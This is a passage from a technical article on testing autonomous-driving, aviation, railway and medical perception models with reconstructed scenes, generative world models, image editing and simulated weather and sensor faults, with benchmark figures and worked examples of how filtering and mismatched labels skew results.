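As a quality check, Theocharous and colleagues ran a detector on the rendered images to confirm that the threatening vehicle was still recognizable. This makes sense for training planners, which was their purpose, but in a perception test it could remove the scenarios in which a detector fails. On 20 accepted scenarios, two driving models detected the vehicle in more than 95% of the frames in which it was visible and 5 to 35 m away. The filtering may partly explain this high rate. The overall rate also obscures a steep decline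 with distance, from 99.5% within 15 m to 71.8% beyond 25 m for one of the models.

RiskStage is much faster because a pretrained network predicts the Gaussians directly from the images, in 22 seconds per scene, instead of optimizing each scene separately. The program inserts a vehicle and keeps the scenario only if the recorded path leads to a collision and it can find a way to avoid that collision.

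| | CriticalScenes | RiskStage |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction per scene | 59.2 minutes (median) | 22 seconds |
| Time per usable scenario | about 19.5 minutes | 112 seconds |
| Source scenes | 53 | 150 |
| Yield | 188 scenarios, 3.5 per scene | at least one scenario in 119 scenes (79.3%) |
| Final check | rendered images and paths | paths |

The tenfold difference in cost per scenario overstates RiskStage's advantage. RiskStage counts a scenario as "valid" if it passes checks on how the vehicles move, whereas CriticalScenes also rejects scenarios with bad images. The reconstruction times aren't directly comparable either. Street Gaussians took Xie and colleagues 20 minutes per scene on their own computer, a third of the time it took Theocharous and colleagues. RiskStage was 11 to 13 times as fast as two video-generation systems that Xie and colleagues ran themselves.

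In a separate experiment, RiskStage succeeded in 104 of 150 attempts on 50 scenes. In 43 of the 46 failures, the inserted vehicle broke the rules for staying on the road, moving realistically or avoiding other traffic. Only one attempt failed because the program found no way to avoid the crash.

The "avoidable" label is generous, though, because the program lets the car brake or swerve at up to 9.43 m/s². A car could not brake or swerve that hard on a flooded road, so adding water to one of these scenarios might make the crash unavoidable. The threats in both systems are vehicles, and the surrounding traffic follows recorded paths without reacting.

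### Runways from satellite images

Satellite images already cover most of the world's airports, which makes runways relatively easy to recreate in synthetic images. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) provides images of runways as a camera on a landing aircraft would record them. Most are synthetic, but the dataset also includes hand-labelled images from real landings. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) expands the dataset to 260 airports and five image sources: Google Earth, Bing Maps, ArcGIS and two flight simulators, X-Plane and Flight Simulator. A single file sets the aircraft's position and orientation, and all five sources can render the resulting view.

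The program labels each image by projecting the runway's corners onto it, which requires accurate coordinates. The public database that Bougacha and colleagues started from was often wrong by several metres, and runway positions also differed between image sources. With a 60° field of view across 1,024 pixels, a 5 m sideways error moves a corner by less than a pixel when the aircraft is 6,000 m away, but by about 16 pixels at 280 m. The team therefore measured the corners separately in each source. They pointed a virtual camera straight down at the end of each runway, used a detector to find the painted stripes there, and converted the pixel positions into coordinates.

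The plan was to collect 30 images per runway from each source, or about 147,000 for some 980 runways, but the final total was around 110,000. Some planned camera positions were inside a hill. Other images lacked runway markings or showed a runway surface that rose and fell every few tens of metres.

A detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. Training on all five sources gave the best average performance. All the images were synthetic, so the comparison doesn't show how well any of the detectors would find a runway during a real landing.

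LARD 2.0 also contains few hazards so far. It covers many airports and approach angles, but only in good weather, because its satellite-based sources cannot produce clouds or changing weather. Bougacha and colleagues plan to use the flight simulators to add clouds, bad weather and night scenes.

### Obstacles on railway lines

Putting real obstacles on a railway line is dangerous and usually forbidden. The freight-yard test with cubes avoided this by simulating the whole scene. *OSDaR-AR* (Nesti, D'Amico and colleagues, 2026) keeps real recordings from a moving train and simulates only the obstacle, such as an animal, a person or a boulder.

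They first combine the train's lidar scans and identify the track, platforms and poles. They then use these to build a very simple digital twin, with flat surfaces for the platforms and boxes for the rails. The twin is only used to put the obstacle in the right place at the right size, so it doesn't need to look realistic. A virtual camera follows the path of the real one and renders the obstacle, along with a mask that marks its exact pixels. The program uses the mask to paste the obstacle into the recording and label it, and adjusts the obstacle's brightness and blur to match the recording. For the lidar data, it casts rays to find the points that the obstacle would have hidden. The original data combines the scans from six lidars and doesn't include each lidar's position, so the program has to treat them as a single sensor.

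A virtual obstacle stays in place on the track only if the virtual camera follows the real one closely. The train's recorded position was often inaccurate, so Nesti and colleagues moved it onto the centre line of the track. This cut the average error from 89 to 22 pixels in one sequence, but in another the error stayed at about 77 pixels. Some of the remaining error may come from the reference points, which they marked by hand. But an obstacle that slides along the track as the train approaches could give a detector a clue that no real obstacle would.

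The finished dataset has 18 sequences totalling 1,800 frames. The original recordings contain only three sequences in which the train moves for 100 frames, so the obstacles vary much more than the surroundings. *SynRailObs* (2025), which uses an image generator to add obstacles to railway photographs, had a similar problem. It took its backgrounds from social media and found few photographs of railways in the dark or in heavy rain.

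## Generative video models and image editing

Simulators and digital twins can show a flood only if somebody models the water. Generative models avoid this work by learning from large collections of images and video what roads, fog and floodwater look like. A tester can then generate a flooded street from a written description. But because nobody has specified each surface in the scene, the tester has to check what the model produced.

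### From noise to video

Most current image and video generators use diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to real images and a neural network learns to remove it. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove it in steps.

A single number is enough to show how one version, called flow matching, works. Russell, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *GAIA-2*, use it to train a driving model at the British company Wayve. Their program picks a random value τ between 0 and 1 and computes

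noisy value = τ × real value + (1 − τ) × noise

If the real value is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and τ is 0.25, the noisy value is −0.1. The network has to predict the real value minus the noise, which is 1.2, from this and all the other noisy values in the video. A correct prediction recovers the real value, because adding the remaining three quarters of the difference to the noisy value gives −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.8.

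Pure noise could turn into many different videos, so the network's first prediction is roughly their average, which would look blurry. The program therefore takes only a small step in the predicted direction before running the network again. GAIA-2 takes 50 of these steps. The early ones settle the scene's layout and motion, and the later ones add fine detail.

To save computation, the steps work on a compressed version of the video, and a second network, the decoder, turns the result back into pixels. GAIA-2 compresses each block of 32 × 32 pixels over 8 frames, or 24,576 colour values, into 64 numbers. If its 960-pixel-wide image covers a 60° field of view, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 100 m away is 14 pixels tall and can fit inside one block. The decoder has to fill in much of that person's appearance from what it learned in training, so generated video may be a poor test of how well a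 detector finds distant pedestrians.

### Steering the result

During training, the network also receives a description of each video and learns to use it in its predictions. Afterwards, testers can supply descriptions of their own. A model that responds to driving actions as well, and so produces the sensor data that would follow from them, is called a world model. Each kind of control leaves something open:

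| Control | What the tester supplies | What the model still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "dense fog at dusk" | how far away objects remain visible |
| Depth map | a distance for each pixel | colours and materials |
| 3D boxes | position, size, heading and class of each road user | clothing, posture, paint |
| Driving action | speed and curvature of the car's path | the surroundings |

Millions of clips are too many to describe by hand, so Basant, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, used one model to write captions and another to detect objects and draw 3D boxes around them. Russell and colleagues also took their boxes from a detector. If such a detector often misses pedestrians in fog, many of those pedestrians will have no boxes in the training data, and the generator may follow its boxes less reliably in fog.

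Developers often use classifier-free guidance to make a model follow rare requests more closely. The program runs the network once with the description and once without it, then exaggerates the difference. If a value is 0.2 without the description and 0.3 with it, a guidance weight of 5 gives 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of general-purpose world models, describes separate weights for the text and the layout. Russell and colleagues leave guidance off by default but use weights between 2 and 20 for rare events and unusual arrangements of road users, so the scenes of most interest for hazard testing depend most on this exaggeration.

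### Keeping cameras and lidar consistent

The views of a car's cameras overlap, so a van at the right edge of one image may also have to appear at the left edge of the next. A model that generated each view separately might make the van white in one and blue in the other. To prevent this, developers use attention, a mechanism that lets each patch of the video draw on information from other patches. GAIA-2 applies attention across up to five cameras and also receives each camera's position, angle and lens distortion. OmniDreams relates each patch to earlier frames from the same camera, and then to the other cameras at the same moment, which takes far less computation than relating every patch to all the others. Other driving models represent the scene in 3D during generation, according to the survey *World Models* (2026).

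Views also have to stay consistent over time. The four-camera version of OmniDreams uses the last 32 frames, about one second of video, plus the first frame. If a truck hides a van for two seconds, the requested box ensures that the van reappears in the right place, but it could look different. Quality also drifts over time. A measure of the statistical difference between generated and real video almost tripled over 20 seconds, even after Basant and colleagues had trained the model specifically to reduce the drift.

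Lidar makes this harder, because the points must match the images in distance as well as direction. A diffusion model can generate a lidar scan in much the same way as a photo, by treating the scan as an image in which each pixel holds a distance. But if a car's size in the camera image implies that it is 20 m away, while the lidar points put it at 23 m, a perception system that combines the two might report two cars, an error caused by the generator. Testers can project the points onto the image to see whether sudden changes in distance line up with the outlines of objects. This reveals sideways errors, but testers need an object of known size to check the distance itself.

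### The Waymo World Model

Waymo's model generates lidar data as well as camera video, whereas GAIA-2 and OmniDreams generate only camera video. Waymo announced the model on 6 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). It is based on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce lidar data like that of its own sensors. Waymo argues that a model trained only on its own driving logs could not draw on situations its cars had never encountered.

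Engineers can control the model in three ways. They can change the car's driving actions, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. They can change the scene layout, including the roads, traffic lights and other road users. They can also use language to change the weather or time of day, or to describe an entirely new scene. The model can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation with camera and lidar data.

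The announcement shows these hazards:

- a tornado, a large fire, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, and snow on a street lined with palm trees
- a vehicle driving the wrong way, a reckless driver leaving the road, a car ahead hitting tree branches, a car with furniture balanced on its roof, and a broken-down truck blocking the road
- an elephant, a lion, a Texas longhorn, a pedestrian in a T-rex costume, and a tumbleweed the size of a car

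The news site The Decoder noted that Waymo shared no benchmark results or independent evaluations. The announcement also gives no measurements of how closely the generated data matches real camera and lidar data or how often the scenes match the requested layout, and no explanation of how the model keeps the images and lidar consistent. Ten weeks after the announcement, a Waymo car drove into floodwater. The announcement's videos show that the model can generate convincing images of a flood, but they are not evidence that Waymo's cars can handle one.

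Floods are also a good reason to ask for lidar measurements. Calm water reflects most laser pulses away from the car, so a real lidar may record few points from its surface. Genie 3 could learn what floods look like from ordinary video, but not how they affect a lidar. Unless Waymo's own recordings included enough standing water, the model might generate a realistic picture of a flood together with lidar points that suggest a solid road. Outsiders currently have no standard way to check this. According to an issue brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model for safety-critical use.

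### Cosmos and GAIA

NVIDIA and Wayve have published much more about how their models work. Cosmos 3 is the latest generation of NVIDIA's general-purpose models, and OmniDreams is a driving model that NVIDIA built from an earlier generation, Cosmos-Predict 2.5. The sizes of Cosmos 3 in this table come from NVIDIA's developer site:

| | Cosmos 3 | OmniDreams | GAIA-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2026 | June 2026 | March 2025 |
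| Parameters | 16 or 64 billion | 2 billion | 8.4 billion |
| Camera views | one in its driving tests | four | up to five |
| Driving video used in training | part of a much broader mix | about 21,500 hours | 25 million two-second clips, about 13,900 hours |
| Road layout | lines and signs at exact positions | lines and signs at exact positions | categories, such as the number of lanes |
| Road users | 3D boxes | 3D boxes | 3D boxes |

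A tester can check whether a system finds the lane markings by comparing its output with the lines requested from Cosmos 3 or OmniDreams. A request to GAIA-2 for a two-lane road does not specify where the lines should be, so it can't be used for this comparison.

Wayve has since released GAIA-3, which has 15 billion parameters and ten times as much pretraining data as its predecessor. James (2025), in *Wayve’s GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation*, reports that it can generate safety-critical variations of a scene and show the same scene from a different vehicle's cameras. The survey *Video Generation Models as World Models* (2026) reports that it can also replay a real drive with a new path for the car while keeping everything else consistent. According to James, early studies found that results closely matched those from real driving and that the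 share of synthetic tests rejected fell fivefold. Without the original rejection rate, we can't tell whether the share fell from 50% to 10% or from 5% to 1%, for example. Wayve is also working with the University of Warwick on a government-funded project to validate such models for safety evaluation.

OmniDreams is designed for closed-loop tests. The single-camera version generates video faster than real time on one high-end graphics processor, partly because further training has cut the denoising steps to two. The four-camera version generates 16 frames at a time, and the simulator has to fix everyone's path for those 533 milliseconds in advance. At 15 metres per second, the car can travel 8 metres before a decision to brake has any effect, so this simulator delay would distort a test of reaction time.

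Basant and colleagues compared four driving models in OmniDreams and in a simulator based on reconstructed scenes. Across 501 scenes, the models ranked in the same order in both. This is encouraging, but three of the four were versions of one model with four, two or one cameras, and removing cameras was unlikely to improve it. The comparison also counted collisions and departures from the road only while the car was within 4 m of its recorded path, so it doesn't show whether the rankings would still match when cars swerve further to avoid a hazard.

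A separate program controls the other traffic in OmniDreams. *BirdDreams* (Dobler, 2026) describes a newer world model from NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST in which traffic reacts to the car's manoeuvres.

### When the video doesn't match its labels

Because a generative model has no stored scene to supply exact labels, the requested layout usually serves as the label, but the model may not follow it. If it leaves out a requested pedestrian, the test counts a miss when the detector correctly reports nothing. If it puts a car in the wrong place, a correct detection may overlap too little with the requested box and count as both a false positive and a miss. If it adds an unrequested cyclist, detecting the cyclist counts as a false positive.

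Even a few omissions by the generative model can inflate a detector's measured miss rate. Suppose testers request 1,000 pedestrians, the model draws 960, and the detector finds 912. The detector missed 5% of the pedestrians drawn, but its miss rate would be 8.8% if testers calculated it from the number requested.

Unrequested objects appear partly because of how developers train these models. Russell and colleagues randomly removed some boxes during training so that GAIA-2 could work with an incomplete list. The network therefore learned from many videos in which real cars had no boxes, and this training does little to limit it to three cars when the list contains three.

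NVIDIA measured how well Cosmos 3 followed its instructions on 486 driving clips. Automatic checkers scored the match with the requested moving objects at 0.64 to 0.67, depending on the model's size, and with fixed objects and road structure at 0.41. People rated the match with the requested road layout more favorably, at about 2.5 out of 3. NVIDIA considers 0.41 close to the highest score the checker can give. If so, most of the shortfall comes from the checker, but the comparison includes no real videos to confirm this.

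For OmniDreams, Basant and colleagues ran a standard 3D detector on generated video and compared its output with the requested boxes. The video scored 0.40 on a variant of average precision. This score partly reflects the detector's own errors, since it would also make mistakes on real video. The score is also an average over 1,000 clips, whereas *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends reporting rare events separately.

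Many hazards have no box in the layout. When Basant and colleagues painted an unusual object, such as an animal, into the first frame, the video often developed visible errors because the object was missing from the layout. They reduced the problem by training a version of the model with some of the moving boxes removed. This makes strange obstacles easier to generate, but the layout does not give their positions in later frames, so the tester needs another source for the labels.

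The problem is worse for standing water. The pass/fail rule for the example in the section on scenarios depended on whether the water was more than 10 cm deep. A tester can prompt a model for "deep water", but the resulting video contains only pixels, with no record of depth in centimetres. Testers could judge whether a perception system notices the water, but not whether the car should have stopped.

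### Rejecting bad scenes with a detector

Because people cannot check every video, developers often run a pre-trained detector on the generated images and discard scenes in which it doesn't find the requested objects. CriticalScenes, the reconstruction system from the previous section, did this. However, this filter can also discard scenes that do contain a requested pedestrian, because the detector can miss one who is hard to see.

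Suppose testers request 1,000 foggy scenes with one pedestrian in each. The numbers are illustrative:

| What happened | Scenes | Misses by the system under test |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian drawn, and the filter finds it | 600 | 30 |
| Pedestrian drawn, but the filter doesn't find it | 300 | 180 |
| Pedestrian not drawn | 100 | 100 |

The model drew 900 pedestrians and the system missed 210 of them, so the true miss rate is 23%. Without the filter, the omitted pedestrians raise the measured rate to 31%. With the filter, only the first row remains and the measured rate drops to 5%. Filtering the scenes to remove bad labels would replace a moderate overestimate with a large underestimate, which is more dangerous in a safety test.

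The size of the error depends on how similar the two detectors are. If the filter and the system under test were identical, the filter would remove every miss and the system would get a perfect score. A filter with a different design and training data should cause a smaller error, but almost any detector will fail in very dense fog.

Testers can estimate how many valid tests the filter rejects by having people inspect a random sample of the rejected scenes. In this example, about three quarters of the sample would contain a pedestrian, which would show that the filter was removing mostly valid tests. Testers can also start with a clear image whose labels people have already checked and add fog without changing anything else.

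### Changing one thing at a time

GAIA-2 can edit a real recording in two ways. The first adds noise to the video, but not enough to erase it, then removes the noise while following a new description. This can turn a sunny drive into a snowy one with the same route and much the same traffic. The second, called inpainting, erases one region and generates new content there, such as a car in a specified box. Both start with a real scene, so the model has less to generate.

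An edit can still change more than the tester wanted, because generative models learn which things tend to occur together. For example, doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, so most X-rays that show a drain also show a pneumothorax. A model prompted to remove the pneumothorax may remove the drain as well.

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) solved this with two masks, which mark regions of the image. It uses a diffusion model trained on 487,680 chest X-rays. For each edit, RadEdit adds noise to the original X-ray, stores the noisy versions, and then removes the noise in steps. Inside the "edit" mask, it follows the text prompt with a high guidance weight of 15. Outside that mask, it ignores the prompt but can make small adjustments to avoid a seam. After each step, it restores the original content inside the "keep" mask, which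 might cover the drain.

Pérez-García and colleagues used the edited images to test whether medical models relied on the wrong clues. In the first test, a classifier had learned to detect COVID-19 from positive and negative X-rays that came from different sources, so it could do well by recognizing the source. The researchers removed only the signs of disease from positive images, producing 2,774 images that the classifier should have called negative. In the second test, they removed the pneumothorax and kept the chest drain. This gave them 628 images with a drain and no pneumothorax, whereas the real test set had only 16. In the third, they added abnormalities to healthy lungs to find out whether a model could still outline the lungs.

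Each test also included a second model with more suitable training data. The lung results are Dice scores, a measure of overlap for which 100 is perfect:

| Edit | Original model, real → edited images | Second model, real → edited images |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 signs removed | 99.1% → 5.5% correct | 74.4% → 76.0% correct |
| Pneumothorax removed, drain kept | 93.3% → 17.9% correct | 93.7% → 81.7% correct |
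| Fluid added to lungs | 97.4 → 93.8 | 95.5 → 93.9 |
| Pacemaker added | 97.4 → 85.0 | 95.5 → 87.3 |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces) added | 97.4 → 85.9 | 95.5 → 88.1 |

The second model makes the results convincing because it should also have failed if the edited X-rays had simply been bad images. It did not fail in the COVID-19 test, so the original classifier's collapse almost certainly came from its reliance on the source of the image. On ordinary test data, the original classifier had looked much better than the more reliable second model.

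The pacemaker result is harder to interpret because both models got worse: the original lost 12.4 points and the second lost 8.2. About two thirds of the original model's drop may therefore be unrelated to its narrower training. Pacemakers may make lungs harder for any model to outline, or the edits may have introduced errors.

To check how well the masks protected the labels, Pérez-García and colleagues added fluid with LANCE, an earlier editing method that uses a text prompt and no masks. The second model's score fell from 95.5 to about 80 on the LANCE edits, compared with 93.9 on the RadEdit edits. LANCE had moved the edges of the lungs, so the original outlines were no longer correct. Labels for driving images could become wrong in the same way if an edit that adds fog also shifts a pedestrian.

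RadEdit still needs some filtering. A model trained on X-rays and radiology reports compares the change in each image with the change in its description, and the program discards edits where the two match poorly. Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that this model may be biased, and they could not guarantee that the remaining images had no unwanted changes. The method also tests only for weaknesses that somebody already suspects. A driving version might remove a pedestrian from a crossing to find out whether a detector has learned to expect people there, but a tester would first have to think of that possibility.

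Some edits invalidate the existing labels. Pérez-García and colleagues could not test how well a model outlines the lungs around an enlarged heart, because enlarging the heart would change the correct lung outline. They suggest enlarging the heart's outline first, adjusting the lung outline to match, and then generating the image.

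## Bad weather and sensor failures across several sensors

When a program adds fog to a clear recording, the existing labels stay valid and testers know how thick the fog is. But cameras, lidar and radar each need a different formula, and the formulas all have to describe the same fog.

### Fog in a camera image

Fog blocks part of the light from each object and scatters daylight towards the camera. The standard model combines the two effects:

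I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

- I is the brightness of a pixel in the foggy image, and J is its brightness in the clear image.
- d is the distance in metres from the camera to whatever the pixel shows.
- β is the attenuation coefficient, in units of "per metre". Thicker fog has a higher β.
- t is the transmission, the share of the object's light that reaches the camera.
- A is the atmospheric light, the brightness of the fog itself.

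Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which the transmission t falls to 5%, which is about 3/β. If β is 0.03 per metre, visibility is about 100 m, and the transmission from an object 50 m away is exp(−1.5), or 22%. Suppose a pedestrian at that distance wears a coat with a brightness of 0.1, the wall right behind has a brightness of 0.6, and the fog has a brightness of 0.75. In the foggy image, the coat rises to 0.61 and the wall to 0.72, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.11.

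The fog program needs a distance for every pixel, but lidar points are sparse and have a limited range. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, tried a program that fills the gaps between lidar points, but it placed the sky 40 to 50 m away, which would leave the sky too clear in the synthetic fog. They therefore estimate distance from the image alone, which handles the sky better but raises the typical error on nearer objects from 1.9 to 3.9 m. If the fog program places a car at 60 m instead of 50 m, 17% of the car's light gets through the fog instead of 22%.

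Programs often take the fog's colour, A, from the sky, which turns the fog blue, although real fog droplets scatter all colours about equally. Mohamed and Huang make the fog grey and limit its brightness to a range based on more than 2,000 real foggy images. Those images were taken in daytime, so the range doesn't suit night scenes in which headlights light up the fog. The formula also assumes that the fog is equally thick everywhere, but real fog is often patchy.

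### Fog in a lidar scan

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so with the same β of 0.03, the echo from an object 50 m away has exp(−3), or about 5%, of its clear-air strength. The droplets also reflect some light back to the sensor, and this false echo can be stronger than the real one.

*Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021) provides the algorithm that Mohamed and Huang use. For each point in a clear scan, it calculates the weakened echo from the object and the strongest echo from the fog. If the object's echo is stronger, the point stays in place but becomes dimmer. If the fog's echo is stronger, the algorithm moves the point to the distance where that echo peaks, creating a phantom point close to the car. It also varies these distances at random, because the phantom points would otherwise form a neat circle around the sensor.

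Mohamed and Huang's version calculates both the attenuation and the false echo from visibility alone. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) argues that this misrepresents fog, because both quantities depend on droplet sizes. Two fogs with a visibility of 100 m may therefore produce different numbers of phantom points, and a lidar may perform well in one but poorly in the other.

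### Rain, snow, spray, glare and standing water

Other conditions affect the sensors in different ways:

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Typical simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | lower contrast, drops on the lens | weaker echoes, false points nearby | slight signal loss and clutter | streaks and blur in images, random drops in the lidar's path |
| Snow | flakes hide objects, snow hides markings | many false points | little effect unless snow covers the sensor | flakes as opaque spheres |
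| Wheel spray | a cloud hides the vehicle | the cloud may look solid | usually little effect | droplets behind each wheel |
| Glare | overexposed areas, lens flare | sunlight adds noise | almost no effect | added flare, background light in the lidar detector |
| Standing water | mirror images of the surroundings | few points from the surface | reflections may create ghosts | a smooth, reflective surface in a ray tracer |

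*4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (Yazgan, Hamdard and colleagues, 2026) simulates rain with a program that generates random raindrops of realistic sizes and calculates how they scatter each pulse. The program weakens echoes, deletes more points at long range and adds false points near the sensor. The tests cover light rain at 12 mm/h and heavy rain at 40 mm/h.

In *MSC-Bench*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) simulate snow with a tool that also calculates reflections from wet surfaces. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *S2R-Bench* that existing benchmarks leave out snow-covered cars, as well as ice and snow on the sensors.

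Simulated spray needs to stay consistent from one frame to the next. Real spray keeps following a truck, so a tracker may treat it as an object. If a program draws new droplets independently for each frame, the cloud flickers and the tracker may discard it. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns more generally that physics-based lidar simulations often oversimplify the weather.

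Glare and standing water depend on the geometry of the scene. Low sun washes out one part of the image and leaves the rest usable, so brightening the whole image doesn't reproduce it. A puddle can reflect objects outside the original image, so a formula applied pixel by pixel cannot add it correctly.

### The same weather for every sensor

Many simulators apply weather to only some of the sensors. In CARLA, rain and fog mainly affect the camera, while lidar and radar continue to produce ideal data, according to Yazgan and colleagues. In fog with 50 m visibility, only 5% of the light from an object 50 m away reaches the camera, and the object's lidar echo should keep 0.25% of its strength. If the simulated lidar returns a perfect scan instead, a system that combines the sensors can pass the test by ignoring the camera and relying on the lidar, which it could not do in real fog.

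Yazgan and colleagues' results show how much this matters. They added rain and fog to the lidar data in a CARLA-based dataset and tested detectors trained only in clear weather. The detectors combine data from up to five connected cars. Some use 4D radar, which also measures height. These are average precision scores in light traffic:

| Sensors | Clear | Heavy rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 69.5 | 63.5 | 36.0 |
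| Lidar and camera | 67.4 | 65.3 | 33.0 |
| Radar and camera | 64.8 | 63.9 | 65.1 |
| Lidar and radar | 74.8 | 75.2 | 64.9 |

The traffic scenarios are the same in each kind of weather. With CARLA's default lidar, the lidar-only detector would therefore have scored about 69.5 in fog as well, and the test would not have shown the drop of more than 33 points.

Radar performed well partly because Yazgan and colleagues left its data unchanged. They did so because earlier studies had found little effect from fog or rain, and no validated model of the effect existed. They also tested simpler, single-vehicle detectors on real recordings from trucks. Adding plain radar data to lidar lowered the score in fog from 25.8 to 24.5, and it rose to 33.8 only after they made further changes to the detector. The lidar-only detector did better in fog than in clear or overcast weather because all the foggy recordings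 came from motorways, where fewer objects block one another.

Testers can prevent mismatched weather by setting one physical value, such as visibility, and calculating every sensor's data from it, as Mohamed and Huang do. Matching severity labels is less reliable. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) criticizes tests that corrupt only the camera or only the lidar, and applies the same severity level to both. But "heavy" fog is the same for both sensors only if both severity scales assign it the same visibility. A weather prompt can also change both sensors' data, as *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) reports for one motorway scene, but the model determines the exact visibility.

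### Injecting sensor failures

A broken sensor can produce bad data while the others work normally, so testers can corrupt one sensor without creating an impossible input. The toolkit from Possenti and colleagues has 94 routines for this: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. They cover hardware, environmental, calibration and software problems, and combinations of these. Each routine reproduces the symptom in the data instead of simulating the broken part. The toolkit labels every frame with the type of fault, the affected component and the severity.

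The toolkit can also inject faults in bursts that affect consecutive frames. Tracking can probably bridge the gaps left by ten isolated missing frames, but if a camera recording ten frames per second loses ten in a row, a car at 15 m/s travels 15 m without a new image.

Testers can inject the most common failures as follows:

- For a dirty lens, they blur or darken a patch of the image. The patch must stay on the same pixels while the scene moves behind it.
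- For lost frames, they delete images at random or repeat the last one.
- For missing lidar beams, they delete whole rows of points. If the beams are 1.33° apart, only two or three of them hit a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 30 m away, so losing every second beam may leave a single row of points.
- For calibration drift, they rotate or shift one sensor's data but let the system keep using the old calibration. A 1° error moves a lidar point 50 m away by 0.9 m, and a 5° error moves it by 4.4 m, more than the width of a lane.
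- For a clock offset, they pair each camera image with an earlier or later lidar scan.
- For the loss of a whole sensor, they replace its data with zeros or send nothing. Testers should reproduce what the real sensor does, because software may handle the two cases differently.

*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) tests calibration errors of up to 5° and 0.5 m, and delays of one to three frames. The duration of these delays depends on the frame rate. If a car approaches at 30 m/s, a one-frame delay misplaces it by 3 m at ten frames per second and by 15 m at two.

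### What a severity level means

Benchmarks usually test each problem at several levels of severity. Liu and colleagues use three, and their definitions include:

| Problem | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog (visibility) | 300 m | 150 m | 50 m |
| Snowfall | 5 mm/h | 35 mm/h | 70 mm/h |
| Cameras lost, out of six | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Chance of losing a camera frame | 33% | 67% | 83% |
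| Lidar beams lost, out of 32 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
| Misalignment between camera and lidar | 1° in 20% of frames | 2° in 40% | 3° in 60% |

The levels aren't evenly spaced in difficulty. According to the fog formula, the lidar echo from an object 50 m away keeps 37% of its strength at level 1, 14% at level 2 and 0.25% at level 3. This probably helps explain why Liu and colleagues found that detector performance held up at the first two fog levels and then dropped sharply at the third. Testing only levels 1 and 2 would have made fog look like a minor problem.

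Benchmark averages also give losing five of six cameras the same weight as fog with 300 m visibility, although such fog is probably far more common.

### Benchmark results

Liu and colleagues tested six detectors that combine cameras and lidar on nuScenes recordings with 16 types of corruption. They measured performance with NDS, which combines average precision with errors in position, size, speed and similar properties. Their resilience score is a detector's average NDS on corrupted data divided by its NDS on clean data.

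| Detector | NDS on clean data | Resilience score |
|---|---|---|
| Is-Fusion | 74.0 | 62.1% |
| SparseFusion | 73.2 | 60.1% |
| CMT | 72.9 | 67.2% |
| BEVFusion | 71.4 | 54.9% |
| TransFusion | 70.8 | 60.1% |
| DeepInteraction | 69.1 | 59.0% |

CMT and BEVFusion are only 1.5 points apart on clean data, but on corrupted data CMT averages about 49 points and BEVFusion about 39. CMT's much larger input images (1,600 × 640 pixels, compared with 704 × 256 for BEVFusion) may explain part of this gap.

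Losing cameras or camera frames had little effect on performance, while removing lidar beams caused large drops, so these detectors seem to depend mainly on lidar. Combined failures could be much worse than single ones, which testing each fault separately would have missed. For example, incomplete lidar echoes did little harm on their own but caused a substantial drop when cameras also failed.

The damage also depends on the task. Liu and colleagues tested four systems that use the same kinds of sensors to map lane boundaries and crossings. In snow, the systems' average precision fell from 62–74 to 19–24, probably because snow hides the road surface.

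Other combinations of sensors have different weak points. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five designs with deliberately misleading data instead of weather. Altering the camera images generally did more harm than altering the radar data, because the designs rely mainly on the camera and filter out doubtful radar points. A second sensor provides little protection if the software can't detect when the first is unreliable.

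Scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports that its detector's average precision fell from 74.9 to 68.5 on nuScenes-C, another corrupted version of nuScenes, so it kept about 91% of its original score. CMT's 67% comes from a benchmark with different corruptions and is based on a different metric. Developers would have to run both detectors on the same corrupted data to find out which is more robust.

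### Which natural rain a sprinkler reproduces

All these tests rely on the simulated weather resembling real weather. People preferred Mohamed and Huang's foggy images to those from an older method in 93% of 440 comparisons. But detectors may respond to details that people don't notice, so testers also need physical measurements.

Physical rain simulators have this problem too, although they spray real water on real sensors. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from two European test facilities that produced averages of 31 and 39 mm/h when set to 50 mm/h. The drops can also differ from those in natural rain, where larger drops fall faster. The sprinklers that Xia and colleagues tested produced many small, slow drops.

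They wanted to know what natural rain a car would experience along a particular path under the sprinklers. They measured the "drizzle" setting of one facility at 45 points in an area 2.4 m wide and 7.2 m long, recording the rain intensity and the size and speed of the drops. Their method has four steps:

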